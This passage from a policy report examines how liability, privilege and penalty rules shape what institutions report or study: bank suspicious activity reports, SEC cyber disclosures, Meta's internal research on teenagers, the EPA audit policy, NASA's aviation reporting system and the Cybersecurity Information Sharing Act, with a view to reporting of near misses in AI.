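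American banks are also far from reporting everything. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, found that 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Even if one report often covered several alerts, the banks must have dismissed a large share of the alerts.

The best evidence that banks overreport out of fear comes from people who work with the reports. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, written for compliance staff, attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners, the officials who inspect banks. It quotes a law enforcement agent who has to sort through the reports: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." This evidence is testimony, and nobody has measured what share of the 4.8 million reports were filed only to protect the bank. Judge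 and Kashyap (2024), an overview of the American system, describes academic and public debate about the system as extremely limited.

### How many reports investigators use

The Bank Policy Institute found that a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The figure comes only from banks that record such inquiries, and the banks wanted lighter rules. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, so 4% probably understates how often reports are used.

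The government's figures look much better because they measure the share of investigations that involved a report, rather than the share of reports that helped an investigation. Among the main suspects in cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one report in FinCEN's database, counting routine cash reports as well as SARs. That percentage could be this high even if nearly all reports went unread.

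FinCEN's data on the FBI allow a rough estimate of the second share. Suspects in five major FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, equal to 0.4% of the number filed that year. But the FBI is one of hundreds of agencies with access, and a report may have helped clear someone or investigate a person outside those programmes.

Official statistics don't settle how useful these reports are. FinCEN reports that 91% of the database users it surveyed found the data valuable, but warns that the low response rate may limit how useful the results are. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in 2022 that the Justice Department's statistics on the use of these reports left out two agencies that track it. In 2024 the GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Cash reports are automatic, though,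 so investigators would probably open fewer of them than of SARs.

### Searching the reports later

Investigators can reply that they never meant to read every report, because a SAR that goes unread when it is filed may connect a bank account to a suspect months later. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, and IRS (2026) figures show that its criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases. This is why investigators resist proposals to collect less. According to the GAO, doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018, and law enforcement agencies feared losing intelligence.

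This reply works for suspects investigators already know about, but less well for crimes nobody has noticed, where the bank's report is supposed to alert them. Only 11.7% of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report to FinCEN, though about nine in ten of those began with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting law, points out that the share of investigations beginning with FinCEN reports has fallen four years in a row.

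Better software strengthens the case for collecting many reports. Takáts assumed that the government learns only whether a bank filed, but a SAR includes a written account, and a language model can read millions of these and pick out the most promising. But software can only use what the bank wrote down, and a bank that files to protect itself has little reason to add that it thinks the customer is probably innocent, which is the information that would help most. Software also makes reports cheaper to write, which in Takáts's model encourages banks to file more.

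Keeping every report can also harm customers. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool, so a report on an innocent person can reach many officials without that person ever knowing.

### Attempts to discourage defensive filing

US regulators have recently tried to reduce low-value reports. In the October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that a bank does not have to review a customer again after filing one. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a requirement to carry out separate reviews. This overcompliance is well documented, because FinCEN itself confirmed that the law had never required the reviews.

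The guidance also said that banks need not document a decision not to file. A Bank Policy Institute survey that Consumer Finance Monitor cites found that completing a SAR takes an average of 21.41 hours, about ten times FinCEN's estimate. Much of that time goes on investigating the alert, which the bank has to do whether or not it files. If it must also write a long defence of a decision not to file, filing a needless report may be no more work. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury official, John Hurley, acknowledging banks' complaint that this paperwork had become "increasingly onerous".

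In April 2026 FinCEN also proposed changing the penalties. Once a bank has properly set up a programme against money laundering, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it (FinCEN, 2026). They would also have to consult FinCEN first. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the proposal's statement that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The proposal comes close to Takáts's fine-free period, but it protects banks for having a sound programme rather than for the quality of their reports.

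The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, but none was final by late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a stockbroker under the reporting law. A cautious compliance officer may give more weight to that fine than to the guidance. The latest filing figures end in September 2025, just before the guidance came out, so they cannot show whether it worked.

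Because SARs are secret, some banks have told their customers too little. Banks asked regulators how they could explain a frozen account without revealing a report. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains the regulators' reply of September 2026, which said that the secrecy rule covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. A bank may therefore tell a customer that it delayed a payment because it suspected fraud.

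### Cyber incidents at listed companies

A cyberattack rule from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also led companies to report more than it required. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which is public.

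Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) reports that many of the Item 1.05 filings in the first five months said the company did not yet know whether the incident was material. In *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*, Jenner & Block presumed that companies were being cautious. A company that files early cannot be accused of missing the deadline, but it may also want to control the news before a leak. Neither firm had direct evidence of motive.

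In May 2024 the SEC official Erik Gerding asked companies to use a separate heading, such as Item 8.01, for cybersecurity incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. His statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024), did not discourage voluntary disclosure. Separate headings let a company show how serious it thinks an incident is, so investors can get the extra information without mistaking every filing for a warning.

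Banks have no separate heading for reports they think are probably harmless. They have immunity when they file a report and risk a penalty when they don't, but neither rule gives them a reason to be candid about how suspicious they are. A regulator would struggle to punish them for exaggerating, because it can rarely reconstruct what an employee knew at the time. If lawmakers applied the same immunity and penalties to near misses in AI, they would probably get more reports but not franker ones.

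## Company research and audits that can become evidence

Banks report on their customers, but a company that studies its own products or factories may produce evidence against itself. Much of this research is voluntary, so a cautious company can decide not to do it.

### Discovery and legal privilege

Discovery can require a company to hand over research reports, slides, emails and chat messages. An internal study may help prove that a product is harmful. It also shows what managers knew and when, which matters because courts judge a company's care partly by what it knew. In many states, a jury can add punitive damages if the company consciously disregarded a danger. State governments that sue over deceptive marketing can compare the study with the company's public statements.

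Attorney-client privilege, which exempts confidential legal advice from disclosure, protects only some of this material. A related rule covers documents prepared for a lawsuit, but neither covers the underlying facts. Employees can generally refuse to reveal what they told the company's lawyer about an accident, but must still answer questions about the accident itself. Under the crime-fraud exception, a company also loses the privilege if it used the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

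### Shavell on learning about a risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when the law gives people a reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so it has the right incentive to learn. Under a negligence rule, its incentive depends on how courts treat ignorance.

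In an invented example, a company thinks a new feature has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous feature will do $50 million of harm unless the company spends $10 million redesigning it. Redesigning it without testing it first isn't worthwhile, because that would cost $10 million to avoid an expected harm of $5 million. But a $1 million test would show whether the feature is dangerous. The company could then redesign it only if necessary, which would prevent all the harm for an average of $2 million: $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of spending $10 million.

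| When the company must pay for the harm | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the feature causes harm | $5 million | $2 million | Test |
| Only if it knew of the danger | $0 | $2 million | Don't test |
| If it knew, or should have tested | $5 million | $2 million | Test |

In theory, asking whether the company should have tested removes the reward for ignorance, but it's hard to prove that a company should have run a test. If plaintiffs succeed less than 40% of the time, the company in the example again does better by not testing.

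Companies have even less incentive to test products already on the market, because the results can help people the product has already hurt win claims against the company. Suppose that, if the feature is dangerous, earlier users have claims worth $40 million that they could prove only with the test results. That adds $4 million to the expected cost of testing, bringing it to $6 million, and the company won't test even where courts punish ignorance.

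American juries often have to decide whether a company should have known about a danger. In a 2026 trial over social media addiction, the jury found that YouTube knew, or reasonably should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form*, 2026).

### The leak of Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed many researchers to study how its products affected people. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems.

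Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised in a public note that October to do more research and publish more of it. But he was also "worried about the incentives that are being set here", because critics were attacking a company for studying its own effects (Zuckerberg, in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). The month before, he had suggested in an email to senior colleagues that Meta might do less of this work and said that Apple didn't seem to do any, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. A court later unsealed the email.

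The email is good evidence that the leak made Meta's leadership reconsider its research. It is weaker evidence about liability, because Zuckerberg was reacting to bad publicity and Apple's advantage was escaping criticism.

School districts suing Meta allege that the company began suppressing findings before the leak. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts allege that Meta ended the project because of this result, while Meta has said the method was flawed.

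### Claims that lawyers restricted research

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn alleges that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He says they told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and that with rare exceptions they edited the results in his reports. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage, the only researcher on her team who specialised in young users, says that lawyers never let her conduct research with children under 13, although she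 was working on a project to lower the minimum age for Meta's headsets to 10. She looked for evidence of harm in public app reviews instead.

Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025) reports that Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. Meta denied any blanket ban on research with young people and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on issues including youth safety since 2022. It also told the *Washington Post* that its lawyers only gave advice and never edited results, and that research leaders chose the studies. The number of approved studies doesn't settle the dispute, because the researchers never alleged a blanket ban. Savage also points out that Meta approved at least one study, on checking users' ages, but never carried it out.

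Another dispute concerns an interview in Germany, where a mother and her elder son discussed a younger son's experience of sexual harm in virtual reality. The researchers say Meta had the record deleted. Meta didn't confirm this, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy law. Sattizahn and Savage reply that the GDPR didn't apply because they neither interviewed the child nor recorded his identity. That reading is too narrow, since the GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it. But the GDPR can also allow a company to keep such information with a parent's consent, which the researchers say they had. Meta may have had a genuine privacy concern, or it may have used privacy law as an excuse, as some American hospitals seem to have done with HIPAA.

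Companies may also avoid research for reasons other than fear of liability. Sattizahn says that Meta avoided learning how many children used its headsets because removing them would have sharply reduced the number of active users. A company with that motive would avoid the research even if nobody could sue it.

### Court rulings on the lawyers' advice

Four sets of internal messages are better evidence of motive, because Meta's researchers wrote them at the time and Meta did not dispute their content. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia, which was suing it, and then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged.

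In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that several Meta documents were not privileged. In her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she wrote that two of them relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned efforts to block or redesign research because of the risk from lawsuits. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception after finding probable cause that Meta had acted on advice to engage in misconduct, but she expressly did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

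A federal court in California examined the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It found that the researchers had discussed rewording the study proposal but had not done so. They had changed a slide deck at a lawyer's suggestion, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, so nobody had destroyed evidence. The court left the lawyers' advice privileged and ordered Meta to hand over the versions from before and after that advice.

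A California state court also upheld the privilege, holding that lawyers may confidentially advise a company on the direction of its future research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes that ruling in support of Meta. The Chamber argues that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless wording, and that companies will stop asking for advice if courts treat such warnings as misconduct. This is a fair description of much legal work, but removing a passage because investigators might use it goes further than correcting its wording.

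In July 2026 the District's appeal court declined to overturn Williams's order. It found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That finding is much weaker than agreement with her decision.

The courts disagreed about privilege and about how far the lawyers' advice went, but both Williams and the federal court found that lawyers took part in discussions about redesigning research on teenagers. Williams read the messages as showing that liability was the reason. The messages are researchers' second-hand accounts of what the lawyers said, and four sets are too few to show how often this happened.

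In August 2026 another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made it harder for companies to use attorney-client privilege to keep research out of evidence. Meta wanted to stop Sattizahn from testifying about his dealings with its legal staff. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which isn't privileged. She said a witness may describe the original report even when a lawyer's instruction to revise it is privileged. But she doubted that Sattizahn's research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

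### Internal research in the trials of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and misled the public about safety. The company had to pay $375 million (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

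A larger federal trial began in Oakland in August, in a case that 29 states brought in 2023. It ended after about a week, when Meta settled with 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add protections for children (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment was about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement doesn't establish that the states were right.

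Nobody can tell from a verdict which documents persuaded the jurors. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, told CNBC that the company's internal findings seemed to contradict its public image. The CNBC article, which Currier quotes, warns that internal research can become a liability and notes that AI companies have invested heavily in similar work.

The New Mexico verdict did not punish Meta for doing research. A company can reduce this kind of risk by describing its findings honestly and acting on them, or by not doing the research at all. Honesty costs money and drives away customers, though, while declining to approve a study costs nothing and leaves little for a plaintiff to find. Some companies may therefore respond to the verdicts by being more candid and others by avoiding research, and it is too early to measure which response is more common.

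### The EPA's audit policy

Factories face a similar problem when they audit their compliance with environmental law, because a thorough audit produces a list of their own violations. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to solve this with a safe harbor, a promise of smaller penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their violations.

Civil penalties for pollution generally have two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for the first part, according to the EPA. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the first part is reduced by 75%. The agency can still collect the company's savings in both cases. It also won't recommend prosecuting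 a company for a crime the company disclosed under the policy.

*Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a lawyers' note, lists the policy's conditions. The company must find the violation voluntarily, so results from monitoring that the law already requires don't count. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before the agency or someone else would have found the violation, and generally correct it within 60 days. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger, or broke an earlier order or settlement.

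The original deadline for disclosure was 10 days. Of the first 274 disclosures, 53 were late, and about half of those met every other condition (FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*). The EPA extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000.

The policy is most likely to bring in violations that saved the company little money. Suppose a violation carries a $100,000 penalty for seriousness and saved the company $30,000. A company that discloses it pays $30,000, while one that stays silent risks paying $130,000. If the company cares only about penalties, it will disclose when the chance of being caught is above 23%. If it found the violation by accident, disclosure costs $55,000 and the chance must exceed 42%. A missing form saves a company almost nothing, so disclosing it costs almost nothing, however unlikely an inspection is.

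Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that reporting and record-keeping violations made up more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed. The violations that the EPA detected itself were very different. Companies may have been clearing up problems that were cheap to fix, or disclosing minor violations to distract inspectors from worse ones.

### Whether inspections make companies confess

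*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined records of disclosures under the audit policy with records of each facility's dealings with regulators. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, which suggests that fear doesn't simply make companies secretive. Facilities were also more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators don't choose facilities at random, so the link between enforcement and disclosure could partly arise because facilities that attract inspectors have more violations to disclose.

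*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, did not find that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, though large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that regulators had caught in the same period. Because every company in the comparison group had been caught, these companies had probably faced more inspections than a typical company, which makes an effect of inspections harder to detect. This is a reason to trust Short and Toffel's result more.

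In a 2007 article on hazardous-waste facilities, Sarah Stafford also found that those inspected often were more likely to disclose violations. Facilities that disclosed a violation then faced a lower chance of future inspection. This gives companies another reason to disclose, but it could reward a company for disclosing a trivial violation to keep inspectors away from a serious one.

The policy's effect on pollution is less encouraging. Stafford notes in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the policy was meant to increase compliance as well as disclosure. But Evans, Liu and Stafford found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance in a sample of Michigan facilities that produce hazardous waste. Chemical plants that used the EPA's policy later had emissions trends similar to those of plants that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of lower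 emissions.

Fear of liability can evidently encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that expects to be caught has a reason to disclose if doing so reduces the penalty. But if disclosure or research would create a large new liability that the company would otherwise probably escape, it has a reason to keep quiet. The EPA could offer lower penalties in exchange for disclosure because it controlled the penalties. It could not do the same for a company like Meta, whose main risk came from private plaintiffs and dozens of state governments.

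### Secret audits or smaller penalties

Pfaff and Sanchirico report that at least 20 states have passed their own laws on environmental audits since 1994. Some of these laws make the audit report privileged, so that regulators and plaintiffs generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. Others reduce or remove penalties for violations that the company discloses and corrects, and Texas's law does both.

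A privilege addresses the fear of creating evidence more directly than smaller penalties do, and it applies even in private lawsuits, so a company can ask its staff to write frankly about what is wrong. But the privilege may protect a company that tells nobody what it found, and neighbours who drink the water may have trouble proving how long the company knew. The EPA has opposed these privileges for such reasons. The public gets more in return for smaller penalties, because a company must report and fix the violation to receive them. But they do less to reassure a company that fears private lawsuits, since disclosure can alert the people who might sue.

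Short and Toffel's finding about immunity supports laws that reduce penalties, at least where the aim is to get violations reported. A privilege could still be useful, because it might lead companies to run more audits and quietly fix what they find, and a count of disclosures would miss those repairs. A narrower privilege, which keeps the report out of court but lets plaintiffs prove the same facts from other sources, would weaken injured people's cases less than a broad one would.

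## Protected reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

Since the 1970s, a narrow protection in American aviation has stopped the regulator from using a pilot's safety report to punish the pilot. Pilots and other aviation workers filed more than 100,000 reports in 2023. In 2015 Congress offered companies broad legal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks, but participation in the government's automated sharing system fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024.

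### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

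The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. But the FAA also enforces aviation rules and can suspend a pilot's licence, so a pilot who reported a mistake would have been confessing to the body that could punish it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

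In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports. NASA also does aviation research, and has no power to discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that the FAA still helps pay for the system and grants the protection. An account on the FAA's safety website attributes much of the system's success to a committee from across the industry that helped design it from the start.

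The new system received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to a 1976 memorandum by Billings, of NASA. People were evidently willing to use it, but the figure doesn't show how many of them would have reported to the FAA.

### From a form to a safety alert

Anyone can file a report, online or by post. The form has space for an account of what happened and a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days. They look for crimes and accidents, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

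An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the form's identification strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, reports no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over the program.

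If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it, but cannot order anyone to act. In the first quarter it sent 130 alerts and received 108 responses, and in 70 cases the recipient was taking action. The fixes are often small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting.

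Analysts combine reports of the same event and put the most useful ones in a public database with names removed. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can see what came of other people's reports and learn from them.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

A federal regulation forbids the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The regulation restricts only the use of the report, so if a controller tells the FAA about the same violation, the FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule.

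In that case, having filed a report can save the pilot from the penalty. Under the circular, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and the pilot can prove that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days. This period starts at the violation, or when the pilot became aware of it or should have. The pilot also qualifies only if the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the five years before the event. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.

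| What the pilot reports | Can the FAA use the report as evidence? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, within 10 days, no violation in the past five years | No | Yes |
| The same violation, after 10 days | No | No |
| The same violation, within 10 days, but with an earlier violation in the past five years | No | No |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No |
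| Accident or crime | Yes | No |

The waiver is less secure than the ban on using reports because it appears only in FAA guidance, which does not have the force of law. Pilots have also lost disputes over what it covers. In a case published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but did not contest a finding that one of the violations was deliberate. The FAA had not used the report against him. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's note, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board decided that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Pilots therefore can't be sure that the waiver will cover a careless mistake.

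### What the reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 in total. Most come from individuals describing events they were part of. According to NASA (2021), airline flight crews filed 52.9% of reports, and pilots in general aviation, which includes private flying, filed another 21.4%.

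Few of these reports now lead to an alert. From 2014 to 2023 NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued roughly 1,560 alerts, or one for every 600 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the program's first quarter, in 1976. Part of the difference may be that several people often report the same event, and that there may have been more obvious hazards to find in 1976. But the waiver also gives pilots a reason to report any mistake the FAA might notice, even if others could learn little from it. This resembles defensive filing by banks, except that an analyst reads every aviation report and can telephone its author.

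The reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report. That share probably changes with their fear of enforcement and the ease of filing. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't mean that flying became safer. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people commonly treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. For the same reason, the number of reports doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. A researcher can use the database to learn how a kind of mistake happens, but needs another source, such as flight recorders, to learn whether it is becoming more common.

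### Reporting through an airline

Many airline employees now report through their employer's Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and generally prefers retraining or another correction to punishment. Airlines also forward these reports to NASA's ASRS. According to a NASA presentation, 149 such programmes at 59 airlines were sending reports to ASRS in September 2010, including 58 for pilots and 37 for mechanics.

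An airline can fix a problem in its own training or procedures faster than NASA can persuade it to. But when employees report to the airline, it may learn who made the mistake and can discipline them, a risk that reporting to NASA had removed. American Airlines' programme for pilots stopped in October 2008 after the airline and the pilots' union failed to agree on how far the programme should protect pilots from company discipline. A promise from the regulator was evidently not enough for pilots who also feared their employer. The airline and the union later restored the programme.

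### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies that detect a cyberattack can help others by sharing its technical traces, such as the address of a malicious website or the fingerprint of a harmful file. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 calls these "cyber threat indicators". Before the act, a company might have worried that customers would sue it for sharing data about them, that regulators would treat cooperation with a competitor as collusion, or that journalists would obtain the information through a public-records request.

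The act addresses each of these worries. *Protection from liability* (U.S. Code, 2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators in accordance with the act. The company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Another part of the U.S. Code exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law and requires the government to withhold the indicators from the public. Sharing them with the government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. The government can't use them in an enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, although they may inform new cybersecurity rules.

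The act's protections are broader than a pilot's in some respects, since they cover private lawsuits and have the force of law. But indicators mostly describe what an attacker did, whereas a pilot's report typically describes a mistake. The act does not reduce the penalty for poor security, so it gives a company little reason to explain how its own failures let the attacker in.

### Falling participation

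The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, created a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Participants connect their computers to it to receive cyber threat indicators in real time, and they may also contribute their own. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, gives figures on the service.

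| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The act was in force throughout these years, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain why participants left. The number of indicators depended heavily on a few large contributors. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. That agency had no reason to fear a customer's lawsuit. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

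The inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA, which had no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), participants also said that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them, such as why an address was suspicious. Some indicators wrongly flagged harmless sites. Smaller companies and agencies lacked the staff and the technical means to contribute in the required format.

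These explanations come from few participants. For the 2022 report, the inspector general spoke to eight organisations. For the 2025 report, it heard from 10 of the 135 it approached, all of them private. The 10 found the service useful, but companies that had left might have answered differently.

Companies may also have moved to other channels. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing improved overall in 2023 and 2024, and listed many alternatives to the automated service, including email, FBI notices and portals for particular industries. The act also protects sharing between companies, and the government has no count of most of it. The figures therefore show that legal protection did not keep participants in one government service, but not whether companies shared less overall.

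### The lapse of 2025

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. The lapse ended protection for new sharing but not for information that companies had already shared. Congress revived the act on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The renewal signed on 3 February was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

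The first lapse, which lasted six weeks, was an accidental test of how much the protections matter. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) says that companies kept sharing threat information while they reassessed their legal risk, and Computer Weekly judged the practical effect limited. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the protections companies may be less willing to share and the exchange of information may even collapse, but nothing like that happened during the lapse.

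A year later, Michael Daniel, who heads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of what companies shared before and during the lapse. Companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew a law with wide bipartisan support, and a bill introduced during the shutdown would have covered the gap retroactively. A permanent expiry might therefore have a much larger effect.

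Congress keeps extending the act for a few months at a time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported in September 2026 that the latest extension would run to 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts the government's contacts with social media companies over what users post, a condition that has little to do with the act's protections.

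Congress no longer relies only on voluntary sharing. A separate 2022 law requires certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government.

### Reporting medical errors

Near misses in aviation usually injure nobody, so keeping a report confidential doesn't deprive a victim of evidence. Confidentiality is much harder to defend for medical errors, because they often do injure someone.

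Denmark has required health workers to report errors since 2004. Employers, health authorities and courts cannot punish them for what they report. Danish patients can claim compensation from a public scheme without proving that anyone was negligent, so they have less need for the reports.

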